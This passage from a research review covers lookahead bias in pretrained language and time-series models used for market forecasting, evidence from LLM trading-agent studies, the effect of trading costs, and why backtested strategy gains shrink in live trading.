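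New data will not resolve much of this soon. A t-statistic of 1.46 over 90 years corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.15 for what the large model adds to the trailing average. If that advantage were real and constant, it would take about 170 years of data in total for the expected t-statistic to reach 2.

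## Can models pretrained on past data be tested on the past?

A ridge regression fitted on data up to 2018 contains nothing from 2019, so a researcher can test it fairly on 2019. With a pretrained model, the developers have already done most of the fitting, using a large collection of text or time series that ends at the training cutoff. If the cutoff is December 2023, a test on 2019 is in-sample, even if the researcher gives the model only data from before each forecast date.

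The problem is most obvious with language models, because their training text includes both the news and later articles about how the market reacted. When such a model rates a headline as good for a share, the rating may come from the headline or from later text linking the event to a rise in the share price, and we can't tell which from the forecast error.

### How little recall is enough

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, write a contaminated forecast as

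$$\hat\mu_t = \mu(X_t) + \gamma L_t\,\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Here $\mu(X_t)$ is the best possible forecast from the information available at the time, and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the part of the outcome that nobody could have forecast. $L_t$ measures how much of the outcome the model learned in training, and $\gamma$ measures how much of what it learned enters the forecast. Both lie between 0 and 1. The expected squared error is then $\sigma^2(1-\gamma L_t)^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $\varepsilon_{t+1}$.

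If $\gamma L_t$ is 0.1, the squared error falls by 19%. If it is only 0.0025, the squared error still falls by 0.5%, about as much as the best monthly predictors achieved in Campbell and Thompson's tests.

Vague recall of an index's level can have a similar effect. Suppose a model can reproduce tomorrow's close with a typical error $e$ of 5%, unrelated to tomorrow's move, and the prompt contains today's close. The best forecast combines the two, and its R-squared against no change is

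$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+e^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is now the daily volatility. At a volatility of 0.95%, that is 3.5%, which would be a remarkable result for an honest daily forecast. If the recall error were 1%, the R-squared would be 47%. A real model would probably not combine the two so well, but it could do much worse than this and still appear skilled.

### What language models recall

According to Gao and colleagues, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu tested recall directly in 2025 by asking a language model for past values of economic and financial variables. For dates before the training cutoff, the answers were often almost exactly right. Neither masking the inputs nor telling the model to respect a historical date prevented this.

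Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked several models how individual American shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving them any data. The guesses of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. Luna got the direction right 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. For periods after Luna's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, and its 95% interval included zero. On the 2022 moves, the correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model.

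A model that can recall past prices does not always use them in its forecasts. Wang also gave GPT-5.6 Luna price data for a share and asked for a forecast of the next 20 days, once with the real name and once without. The forecasts with names were no better, although the model could reproduce much of what had happened. In the notation above, $L_t$ was large but $\gamma$ was apparently close to zero. This result covers one model and one kind of question, so it doesn't show that historical tests of other models are safe.

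### A test for recall

Gao and colleagues developed a test that measures $L_t$ directly and then checks for signs that $\gamma$ is above zero. Their main application uses Llama-3.3-70B, whose cutoff is December 2023, and 91,357 news headlines about 1,587 American companies from 2012 to 2023. It has three steps:

1. Give the model a company's name and a date, and nothing else. Ask whether the share price rose or fell that day, and allow the answer "unknown".
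2. Read off the probabilities that the model assigns to "up" and "down". Their sum is the *lookahead propensity*, which is near 1 if the model commits to a direction and near 0 if it abstains.
3. Ask the model to rate the previous day's headline as good, neutral or bad for the share. Regress the next day's return on this rating, the propensity, and the product of the two.

A positive coefficient on the product means the rating forecasts better where recall is stronger. Kodak is an extreme case. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Given only the company's name and the date 29 July 2020, the model assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "up".

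Over the whole sample, a rating one step higher, for example good instead of neutral, predicted a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when the propensity was 0 and 0.30 points higher when it was 1. The recalled direction alone also predicted returns, although the first prompt contained no news. It did so only in the half of the sample with high propensity, which is hard to explain by anything except recall.

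The comparison of ratings is less conclusive. The average propensity was highest in 2020, at about 0.88, but prices moved so much that year that headlines would probably have had larger effects anyway. For 2024, after the cutoff, the coefficient on the product was not significant. This is weak confirmation, because the propensity was below 0.0001 for all 7,806 queries and so barely varied. The headline rating predicted returns about twice as strongly in 2024 as before the cutoff, so recall can't be the only source of its forecasting power.

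This test would be difficult to apply to an index because one index has only about 250 daily outcomes a year, whereas Gao and colleagues had tens of thousands of company-date pairs.

### Models that stop at a date

A researcher can avoid the problem by training a separate model for each year. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *DATEDGPT* for each year from 2013 to 2024. They trained each model from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages crawled no later than the cutoff year. They then taught each model to follow instructions using data built from pages of the same year, because existing instruction data often come from recent language models and could have leaked later knowledge.

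Yan and colleagues then rated 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. In the clean test, the model with the previous year's cutoff rated each year's headlines. In the contaminated test, the 2024 model rated all of them. The table also includes PIT, a family of larger dated models from another team. Returns are the number of basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) that a rise of one standard deviation in the rating added to the next day's return.

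| Model | Return, clean | Return, contaminated | Sharpe ratio, clean | Sharpe ratio, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT, base version | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT, fine-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 |

For DatedGPT, contamination raised the return by 17% and the Sharpe ratio by 14%. The paper's headline figure for the bias, 26.4 basis points, is the return associated with one standard deviation of the difference between the contaminated and clean ratings. This difference predicted returns almost as well as the clean rating did, but it changed the total return much less because the two ratings usually agreed.

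Some of the gain may come from the 2024 model's slightly better reading ability, since it averaged 41.8 on language tests, against 39.4 for the 2013 model. Yan and colleagues think data quality is an unlikely explanation, because the clean PIT models performed steadily after 2014. A third family, ChronoGPT, showed no significant bias, but its forecasts were weak. The Sharpe ratios exclude trading costs.

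Dated models are weak. DatedGPT has 1.3 billion weights, and its 2024 version scored 23.7% on MMLU, a four-option exam where guessing gives 25%. Results from such models therefore can't show how well a leading model would forecast without contamination. The bias could also be larger in leading models, because larger models can store more of their training text.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it does | Main cost |
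|---|---|---|
| Masking names and dates | Makes recall less likely | Context can still identify the period, and useful knowledge is lost |
| Testing after the training cutoff | Rules out recall if the stated cutoff is correct | Leaves a short test period |
| Dated models | Allow tests over many years | Requires training many models, which are weaker |
| Suppressing later knowledge | Lets a researcher keep using a large model | Untested on index forecasts |
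| Live tests | Rule out any knowledge of the outcome | Slow, and impossible to repeat |

Masking works especially badly for an index, because its history is distinctive. A researcher can remove the name and rescale the level to 100, but a fall of 12% in one day still narrows the date to a handful of days in a century. Masking can also change a model's behaviour in other ways. When Wang let language models trade the same periods with real and with masked names, the run with real names was more exposed to the market in 38 of 43 pairs.

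A test on data from after the cutoff is easy to run and avoids training contamination, but it usually covers only a year or so. By the power calculation given earlier, a model with a daily R-squared of 0.5% needs about three years of forecasts to reach an expected Clark-West statistic of 2, and newer models will probably have replaced it by then. Researchers also have to trust the developer's stated cutoff. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, add that a fall in performance after the cutoff does not by itself prove that the model relied on recall, because market conditions change too.

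Live tests also have the problem of being short. Wang cites a live benchmark that ran for 50 days, and an annual Sharpe ratio measured over 50 days has a standard error of about 2.2. Models released later cannot trade those days under the same conditions.

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, propose correcting a large model's output without retraining it. They train one small model on the later text to be forgotten and another on earlier text. If $P(w)$ is the large model's probability for the next word $w$, and $p(w)$ and $q(w)$ are those of the later and earlier small models, the corrected probability is proportional to

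$$P(w)\left[\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right]^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If the later model gives a word a probability of 0.4 and the earlier one gives it 0.1, then $\alpha = 1$ cuts the word's weight to a quarter before rescaling. The method greatly reduced a large model's recall of past company mergers. But it is sensitive to the format of the answer, and if the small models expect a different layout from the large one, the correction can become noise. Merchant and Levy did not test it on forecasts of index returns.

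### Pretrained time-series models on index futures

Pretrained time-series models learn from numbers instead of text, and can forecast a new series without further fitting. The main tests in Upadhyay's futures study covered five of them: Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex.

Each model received the last 400 one-minute records and forecast the return over the next 5, 30, 60 or 120 minutes. Upadhyay tried four forms of input: prices, log returns, log returns divided by recent volatility, and a "volume clock", which starts a new record each time a fixed number of contracts has traded. Five models, four inputs, four horizons and two markets make 160 combinations.

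Upadhyay made all development choices on data from 2023 and 2024, then froze the analysis plan on 2 November 2026 and recorded a digital fingerprint of the file. Upadhyay froze the main tests and the code early on 4 November, and about five hours later scored the forecasts for the blind period, which ran from January 2025 to April 2026 for the S&P 500 and to May 2026 for the Nasdaq-100. That evening, Upadhyay scored the forecasts for a hold-out set of 39 days in September and October 2026.

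None of the 160 combinations beat the no-change forecast in the blind period. The best had an absolute error 0.7% higher than no change, and each combination's 95% interval contained only errors larger than no change's. By the formula given earlier for random forecasts, a model with no information would have an excess error of 0.7% if its forecast moves were about 12% as large as the actual ones. Hansen's test of superior predictive ability, which allows for the number of combinations tried, gave a p-value of 1.000 in both markets. On the hold-out set, where Upadhyay did not run the volume clock, none of 120 combinations beat no change, and the lowest error was 1.1% higher.

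Changing the input mostly changed the size of the forecasts. Log returns brought the five-minute errors closer to those of a no-change forecast, but usually increased the errors at longer horizons. The volume clock gave the largest errors, up to 139 times those of no change, probably because the models had to forecast hundreds of steps ahead. In the development data, Upadhyay also rescaled each forecast to the size that fitted best in hindsight. The lowest error was then 0.35% below that of no change, less than the 0.5% improvement Upadhyay had required in advance. A ridge regression on the same inputs had errors between 0.6% below and 0.2% above those of no change, and no pretrained model improved on it in either test period.

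When Upadhyay randomized the signs of real one-minute returns, the models still predicted moves about as large as on the real data, so they produce directional forecasts even when the direction is random.

Contamination cannot explain this failure, since it could only have helped the models. Upadhyay also found no sign of it in the earlier data. For example, at 30 minutes on the Nasdaq-100, one Chronos model's error was 1.086 times that of a no-change forecast in years before the model's cutoff and 1.084 times in later years.

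### The volatility gain

One result passed its preregistered test. With volatility-scaled returns as input, Moirai 2.0 forecast five-minute volatility better than HAR, the regression on average past volatility. The score was QLIKE, which for a forecast variance $h$ and an actual variance $v$ is

$$\frac{v}{h} - \ln\frac{v}{h} - 1 .$$

The score is zero for a perfect forecast and penalises underestimates more than overestimates. Moirai's score was 2.9% lower than HAR's on the Nasdaq-100 and 1.9% lower on the S&P 500.

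But Upadhyay had divided each return by an exponentially weighted average of past volatility before giving it to Moirai, then multiplied the model's output by the same average to get the final forecast. The average alone beat HAR by 4.5% and 3.2%, so Moirai was significantly worse than a one-line formula already used to prepare its input. No model beat HAR at horizons of 30 minutes or longer, and none beat it at any horizon on the hold-out set.

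A result for daily returns did not hold up under a similar check. Kronos-small ranked the next day's Nasdaq-100 returns with a correlation of 0.116 over 349 days (p = 0.015). Trading one small futures contract on the sign of its forecast earned \$4,682, while holding the contract throughout earned \$13,587. The best 5% of random trading rules earned more than \$16,219. On a later sample of 119 days the correlation was −0.008, though that sample is too short to rule out a true correlation of 0.116. On the S&P 500, the same signal failed in the blind period and then passed both tests on the later sample, with a correlation of 0.228. Upadhyay reported this but did not claim it as a success, because it was one of four results examined and the main test had already failed.

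### Upadhyay's own caveats

The study covers only two index futures in one asset class, and apart from Kronos it tested the models only as their developers released them. It also had limited statistical power, as the planted signals described earlier showed.

Its preregistration is weaker than one in a public registry, because Upadhyay kept the fingerprints in local logs and did not keep earlier versions of the plan. Before the freeze, the data-preparation code had also printed the average and standard deviation of returns in every period, including the blind one. A separate AI agent, rather than a human reviewer, checked the work by rescoring the saved forecasts and rerunning about 250 per model. These weaknesses give little reason to doubt the main result, because every combination lost, so choosing among them could not have produced a win.

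### Other tests of pretrained time-series models

Noguer i Alonso and Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, studied shares in five large American companies: Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, JPMorgan Chase and Meta. They forecast each share's simple and log returns up to 20 trading days ahead, which made ten tasks. Pretrained models had the lowest error in eight of the ten, compared with neural networks trained separately on each share.

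The gains over a forecast of zero return were only about 0.1%. A one-sided Diebold-Mariano test found a significant improvement for two pairs, Chronos on Amazon and Moirai 2.0 on Alphabet. If the researchers tested all six pretrained models on all five shares, one or two of the 30 pairs would probably pass at the 5% level by luck. The study is good evidence that a pretrained model can save the work of training a network for each share, but weak evidence that it can forecast returns.

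*Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) is a far larger study, covering daily returns on shares in 94 countries and regions over 34 years. It compares three ways of using the models: as released, after further training on financial data, and trained from scratch each year on financial data up to that date. The third method removes contamination. It takes far less computing for time-series models than for language models because time-series models can be small, and one that did well has only 20 million weights.

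The table shows results for American shares from Chronos with 512 days of price history. CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, is the benchmark. The Sharpe ratios, before trading costs, are for portfolios that buy the shares with the highest forecasts and sell those with the lowest.

| Model | Out-of-sample R-squared | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos as released | −1.37% | 2.92 |
| Chronos after further training | −1.89% | 0.07 at most, over all lengths of history |
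| Chronos trained yearly from scratch | Below CatBoost | 5.42 |
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 6.39 |

Chronos as released had an R-squared of −46.86% when given only five days of history. Training on more data helped, and one small model trained on worldwide data reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62. But these portfolios trade every day, and every model in the researchers' cost tables had a negative Sharpe ratio when trading costs were highest. The results are for ranking shares, which may be more predictable than the direction of an index.

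Other 2026 studies reached the same main conclusion. Upadhyay, Konat and Sarwas found that four pretrained models did no better than a random walk on 19 bond and currency instruments, and Zhong, Fu and Zhu found that such models did not beat simple volatility formulas on 5,000 Chinese shares.

### The evidence in language-model trading papers

Most published tests of language models in finance simulate trading, so they face contamination along with the usual problems of backtests. Zhang's audit started with 91 papers from a curated collection, and 75 of them contain a trading test. Zhang saved the list of papers, the coding rules and five hypotheses in a dated record before classifying any paper.

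| Feature of the 75 trading tests | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct no trading costs | 38 | 51% |
| Deduct a flat rate | 30 | 40% |
| Estimate costs from market data | 7 | 9% |
| Do not discuss contamination | 30 | 40% |
| Acknowledge contamination without controlling for it | 24 | 32% |
| Test after the cutoff, trade live or use a dated model | 21 | 28% |

The median test lasts 12 months, and 18 papers tested on six months or less. A Sharpe ratio measured over 12 months has a standard error of about 1. Thirteen papers report a Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, with a median of 2.0, so the typical headline result is only about two standard errors above zero, before adjusting for the number of strategies tried.

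The share of all trading tests that had no control for contamination, 72%, summarizes the field better than Zhang's figure of 98% (50 of 51) for papers exposed to contamination. Those 51 papers consist of 22 whose tests are known to overlap the training data and 29 that don't give enough information to tell. The 98% is high partly by definition, because the group excludes papers known to have tested after the cutoff.

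There were too few papers to properly test two of Zhang's predictions, namely that papers with longer tests and papers that deduct costs would report lower Sharpe ratios. Zhang sells research tools in this area, but others can check the counts using the published codes and quotations.

Xu and colleagues examined fewer papers in more depth. They chose 18 studies to cover the main types of system and judged each on six questions. None of the 14 studies to which the question of timing applied fully documented when each kind of information became available. Eleven of 16 gave no information about what their model might have absorbed in training. The paper is inconsistent about how many studies adequately covered different market conditions, with four in the text and six in the table.

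Some of the faults Xu and colleagues describe would remain even if contamination were perfectly controlled. One system, FinMem, set its risk level to the value that gave the highest return in the test period. Another, FinCon, traded only shares with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined, so news coverage during the test period affected which shares were included. Xu and colleagues did not rerun any system, and their sample is too selective to estimate how common these faults are.

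### Skill or market exposure

Even in an uncontaminated trading test, gains from a rising market can look like skill. Wang tested six language models as trading agents, programs that ask a model what to buy and sell. Every fifth trading day, each agent could trade any of 56 large American stocks and hold up to ten of them. Wang gave the agents only headlines published before the market closed, filled their orders at the next day's open and deducted costs.

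The three test periods were a rally in 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. The table shows total returns when the agents saw masked names.

| Strategy | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of averages for the six models | −0.6% to 8.1% | −8.4% to 1.4% | 0.9% to 25.4% |
| Fund tracking the S&P 500 | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| All 56 shares in equal amounts | 11.4% | −12.4% | 40.1% |
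| Simple trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |

All six models lost less than the index in 2022 because they held much of their money in cash. In a short test during a falling market, this could look like skill. The 40.1% figure for holding equal amounts of all the shares reflects survivorship bias, because Wang chose companies that are large today.

To separate exposure from skill, Wang regressed each run's daily return above Treasury bills on four factors:

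$$r_t = \alpha + \beta_1 M_t + \beta_2 S_t + \beta_3 G_t + \beta_4 W_t + \varepsilon_t .$$

$M_t$ is the market's excess return. The other factors are the extra returns of small companies, of growth companies and of recent winners. The constant $\alpha$, called *alpha*, is the return that these exposures do not explain, so it is the part that could reflect skill at choosing shares. For example, an agent with $\beta_1 = 0.5$, no other exposures and zero alpha would earn 5% above bills in a year when the market earned 10% above them.

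None of the 91 runs, with masked or real names, had a significant alpha. In the median run, the four exposures accounted for 78% of the return. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. A single run covers only about a year, and its alpha has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points, so it would have needed an alpha of around 14% a year to be significant. The average over all runs is much more informative, but it comes from only three market periods. Two runs of the same model in the same period that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, more than half the gap between the best and worst models in 2026.

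Wang also replaced the share in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, a run's decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, where 50 would indicate no skill.

The agents' use of news did not measurably improve their returns either. They preferred shares with positive headlines, but in paired runs of two models, removing all headlines changed the total return by −0.3 percentage points, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.7.

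A date error can make news look valuable. Wang tested a rule that buys a share after good earnings news and sells it short after bad news. When headlines were matched to the closing price of the same calendar date, the rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade. When the rule used each headline's actual publication time and traded at the next open, it lost 0.07% per trade. Companies often publish results after the market closes, so the first version was trading on news that had not yet been published. This leak does not come from the model's training, so using a dated model or testing after the training cutoff would not remove it.

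## Why do backtested gains shrink in live trading?

A forecast can have skill and still lose money, because the gain from predicting the direction correctly is small and every trade has a cost. Even rules that did well in a backtest usually earn much less in live trading.

### From accuracy to profit

Suppose a rule buys the index when it forecasts a rise and sells it short when it forecasts a fall. It gains the size of the day's move when it is right and loses that amount when it is wrong. If its accuracy $p$ does not depend on the size of the move, its average daily gain before costs is

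$$(2p-1)\,\mathbb{E}|r| .$$

If a rule predicts an index's daily direction with 51% accuracy and the average absolute move is 0.7%, its expected gain is 0.014% (1.4 basis points) a day, or about 3.5% a year. At a daily volatility of 0.95%, its annual Sharpe ratio would be about 0.23, and it would take about 73 years of trading for its expected t-statistic to reach 2.

Accuracy can also vary with the size of the move. A rule that is right on four days when the index moves 0.5% and wrong on one day when it moves 3% is 80% accurate but loses 1%. A paper that reports accuracy should therefore also report the average gain.

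The *breakeven cost* is the cost per unit of value traded at which a rule's profit falls to zero:

$$c^* = \frac{\text{average daily gain before costs}}{\text{average value traded per day}} .$$

A trading rule's breakeven cost is its average daily gain before costs divided by the average amount it trades each day, both as proportions of the portfolio. Switching from long to short means trading twice the portfolio's value, since the trader sells the holding and then sells the same amount short. If a rule gains 1.4 basis points a day and its forecast changes direction on half of all days, it trades one portfolio value a day on average and breaks even at a cost of 1.4 basis points. A rule with the same daily gain that changes direction once every 20 days trades a tenth as much and breaks even at 14 basis points.

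Trading an index can cost much less than that. The main S&P 500 futures contract is worth \$50 per index point, or about \$365,000 at an index level of 7,297. Its price moves in steps of 0.25 points, or 0.34 basis points. A trader who buys at the asking price or sells at the bid pays half the gap between them, which is 0.17 basis points when the gap is one step. The largest S&P 500 fund, SPY, traded between about \$723 and \$745 in mid-2026, according to Oraclum's *ORCA's Q2 performance review*, so half of a one-cent gap is about 0.07 basis points. These are minimum costs, since fees add to them, the gap widens in volatile markets, and large orders move the price.

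Trading individual shares can cost far more. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 basis points per trade for a retail customer buying large American shares in 2024, with 15 for commission and 3 for the effect on the price. The table shows how accurate a rule has to be if it trades its portfolio's full value each day and the average move is 0.7%.

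| Cost per trade (basis points) | Accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (about the minimum for S&P 500 futures) | 50.1% |
| 1.4 | 51.0% |
| 5 | 53.6% |
| 10 (the fee in Fama and Blume's test) | 57.1% |
| 18 (the retail estimate for shares) | 62.9% |

A rule that is right 51% of the time could therefore make money in index futures, but with trading costs of 18 basis points it would lose about 16.6 basis points a day. About half of the language-model trading studies described earlier leave out costs, so their results can't show whether a strategy would make or lose money after costs.

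### Why a mostly-long rule needs a comparison with buy-and-hold

The S&P 500 rises on about 53.7% of days. By the formula above, a rule that forecasts a rise every day gains about 5 basis points a day, nearly four times as much as the 51% rule. It also makes no trades after the first purchase.

If $w_t$ is the rule's position on day $t$ (1 for long, 0 for cash, −1 for short) and $r_t$ is the index's return above the bill rate, the average gain splits into two parts:

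$$\mathbb{E}[w_t r_t] = \mathbb{E}[w_t]\,\mathbb{E}[r_t] + \mathrm{Cov}(w_t, r_t).$$

The covariance between a rule's position and the index's return measures timing, and the rest of the rule's return comes from holding the index. Suppose the index earns 12% above bills in a year, and a rule is long on 80% of days and short on the others. Its average position is 0.6, so it would earn 7.2% on average if it picked the days at random. If a backtest shows 9%, timing contributed 1.8 points, and holding the index throughout would have earned more.

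A rule that moves between the index and cash should be compared with a constant mix that has the same average position. If the rule holds the index 80% of the time, the portfolio to beat is 80% index and 20% bills.

### Published patterns in individual shares

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 characteristics that 80 earlier studies had used to predict which shares would do better. For each characteristic, they built a portfolio that buys the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and sells short the fifth with the lowest. They then compared the portfolio's returns during the original study's sample period, between the end of that period and publication, and after publication.

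| Period | Average length | Average return per month | Fall relative to the original sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The declines are estimated from a regression that compares each portfolio's returns with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from declines calculated from the simple averages.

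The design separates luck from the effect of publication. If a pattern was partly luck, its return should fall as soon as the original sample ends, before most investors know about it. A further fall after publication suggests that investors read the paper and traded on it. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall before publication as the most that statistical bias could explain, because some traders probably saw early drafts. That leaves at least 32% for the effect of publication. They rejected the hypotheses that returns stay the same after publication and that returns disappear.

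McLean and Pontiff deliberately left out index timing, so their study provides little direct evidence on it. The evidence on indices comes mainly from studies described earlier, such as Sullivan and colleagues' test of trading rules on the Dow, where the best rule's returns fell sharply after 1986.

### Strategies that banks sell

Banks sell rule-based strategies to large investors, usually by showing how the rules would have performed in the past. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez compared these backtests with live results in a 2017 paper. According to MathInvestor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), they started with about 3,000 strategies and kept the 215 distinct ones with enough data. These averaged 10.7 years of backtested results and 4.6 years of live results.

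LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* covers strategies from 15 banks in several asset classes. Their median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in backtests and 0.31 live, a fall of 73%. Among equity strategies, the median fall was 80%. The financial crisis explains only a little of this. MathInvestor reports that the median fall was still 62% when the researchers compared three-year periods that avoided 2008 and 2009.

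Selection alone could produce a fall this large. Over 10.7 years, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.31, so the gap of 0.89 is about 2.9 standard errors. By the growth law described earlier, choosing the best of about 300 independent versions, all with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.31, would produce a gap of this size on average. If a bank tried fewer versions, selection would explain only part of the fall.

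Suhonen and Lennkh later studied the live results of 349 strategies from 17 banks between 2008 and 2017. LeCompte, in *Alternative Beta Live*, reports an average return of 0.80% a year above the safe rate, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.88. This implies a volatility of only 0.9% a year, so the ratio probably describes a portfolio of all the strategies, whose fluctuations mostly cancel out. It therefore can't be compared with the median of 0.31 for a single strategy. The equity strategies had a Sharpe ratio of 0.21.

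*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of backtested and live returns, covering 1,726 strategies that ten institutions sold between 2009 and 2025. About 39% of them trade equities. Liu, who works for the asset manager that supplied the data, rescaled each strategy to a volatility of 10% a year and compared its returns in the 12 months before launch with those in the 12 months after. The average return fell from 4.1% to 1.0%, and for equity strategies from 4.1% to 1.1%. These figures exclude trading costs and strategies that institutions designed but never launched, which were probably worse.

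Volatility changed much less than returns after launch. In their first live year, 49% of the strategies were more volatile than in the year before, about what chance would give. An investor could therefore have used the backtest to estimate a strategy's risk, but not its return. Strategies that returned ten points more than others before launch earned only about 1.4 points more afterwards.

### User-written algorithms

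Thomas Wiecki and colleagues published a similar comparison in 2016, using 888 algorithms that members of the public wrote on Quantopian, an online platform for testing trading rules. They tested each algorithm on market data from after its author wrote it. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later Sharpe ratio. The gap between the two was larger for algorithms whose authors ran more backtests, which is direct evidence of selection. As Yin and colleagues point out, Wiecki's team ran every test in the same simulation program, so differences between programs can't explain the gap.

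### What evidence separates the causes?

If selection causes backtested gains to shrink, rules with more adjustable parts should fall further short of their backtests, because they give a researcher more versions to choose from. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez found this pattern. According to MathInvestor, the Sharpe ratios of the most complex strategies fell by about 30 percentage points more than those of the simplest. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a study of published patterns in individual shares, also found that the number of operations needed to calculate a signal helps predict how much its Sharpe ratio will fall.

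McLean and Pontiff found that returns in the first 12 months after the original sample were about the same as before. This fits selection bias less well than their other results do, because gains due to luck should disappear immediately. They warn that results for such short periods are imprecise.

If traders who learn of a pattern are removing it, the pattern should fade most where trading is cheap. McLean and Pontiff found that portfolios of small, volatile or thinly traded shares, which are expensive to trade, kept higher returns after publication. Trading volume also rose after publication, as did short selling of the shares predicted to do worst. Each portfolio's returns became more correlated with those of other published patterns, as one would expect if the same investors were trading them all. A reward for bearing risk would not explain these changes, because investors who already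 demanded it would have no reason to give it up after reading about it.

The timing of the fall is harder to interpret because trading became cheaper over the same decades. McLean and Pontiff checked this by comparing each portfolio with the average of all the portfolios in the same month. Returns were 0.179 percentage points a month lower after the sample period and 0.310 points lower after publication. The difference, 0.131 points, is the part of the fall that begins with publication, and it equals about 23% of the original return instead of 32%. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* found that publication year alone explains 30% of the variation in how much Sharpe ratios fell, and that the fall grew by five percentage points with each later year. That pattern fits both explanations, since later researchers had searched through more signals and later traders copied them faster.

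Changing markets should affect similar strategies together. To test this, Liu subtracted from each strategy's return the average return of the other strategies of the same type. The coefficient linking returns before and after launch then fell from 0.137 to 0.034. Part of that fall may come from a change of units, because Liu rescaled the live returns to 10% volatility only in the first calculation. But the t-statistic, which doesn't depend on units, also fell, from 5.5 to 2.6. Much of what the backtests predicted was therefore the performance of a whole type of strategy, and only a little was specific to the strategy being sold.

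Liu also argues that strategies launched after an unusually good year for their type disappoint most. Returns rose by about 0.8 points after launch for the fifth of strategies launched in the weakest conditions, but fell by about 3.5 to 4.5 points for the two fifths launched in the strongest. This shows that a good year for a type of strategy tends not to continue. Liu's regression evidence is less convincing. The coefficient linking a type's recent success to the later change in a strategy's return relative to similar strategies is +0.716, which Liu interprets as a larger fall. But Liu defines the change as the live return minus the backtested one, so a positive coefficient means a smaller fall. The arithmetic also pushes the coefficient up, because a good year for similar strategies lowers a strategy's relative return before launch.

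Liu's rule for discounting backtests should be used with care for a similar reason. In one example, a strategy with a backtested return of 12%, launched when strategies of its type had done 1.5 standard deviations better than usual, has an expected live return of −5.9%. The rule deducts five points for each standard deviation. But the weakest and strongest fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart, and their changes in return differed by only about five points, or less than two points per standard deviation.

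Trading costs can't explain the falls that McLean and Pontiff or Liu measured, because both studies used returns before costs, but they would reduce the returns that remained. Replacing every share in a long-short portfolio each month means trading four times the value of one side, so a monthly return of 0.264% has a breakeven cost of 6.6 basis points, well below the retail estimate of 18. If the portfolio replaced only a tenth of its shares each month, the breakeven cost would be 66 basis points.

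### When two programs disagree about the same rule

Some of the gap between a backtest and a live record may come from the backtesting software. Yin and colleagues ran 15 strategies through five simulation programs, using the same prices from 2020 to 2024 for 180 S&P 500 shares. They divided the shares into 30 groups of six and repeated the comparison on each group.

Without trading costs, all five programs gave identical results for the strategy that Yin and colleagues used as a check. With costs, total returns over the five years differed by less than 0.5% between any two programs for 12 of the 15 strategies. The differences were largest for strategies that trade a lot, and reached 3.71% for one that replaced its whole portfolio every month. Yin and colleagues convert this to \$37 million a year for a \$1 billion portfolio, but the difference built up over five years, so the yearly figure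 should be about a fifth of that. No strategy had a positive Sharpe ratio in one program and a negative one in another.

Errors in how a program handles costs can distort a backtest much more. Backtrader, a widely used free program, divides the commission rate by 100 unless the user changes a setting, so a user who enters 0.0018, meaning 18 basis points, is charged only 0.18 basis points in the simulation. For the 51% rule, this would turn a daily loss of 16.6 basis points into a gain of 1.2. Another program, NautilusTrader, stopped after 62 of the 1,258 trading days without reporting an error. Yin and colleagues corrected Backtrader before the comparison and left NautilusTrader out, so the small differences in their main results are between programs that had already been checked.

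Researchers can test their own software with little effort by running the rule in a second program, first without trading costs and then with the intended ones. If the two programs' results differ without costs, the likely cause is the prices, dates or orders. If they differ only when costs are included, the likely cause is the cost settings.

### Many published patterns do replicate

Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen reached a more favourable conclusion in 2023, finding that most of the 153 patterns they studied in individual shares across 93 countries replicate. According to Liu, the strongest patterns did weaken after publication, but the decline fits investors learning the true size of the return better than it fits pure data mining.

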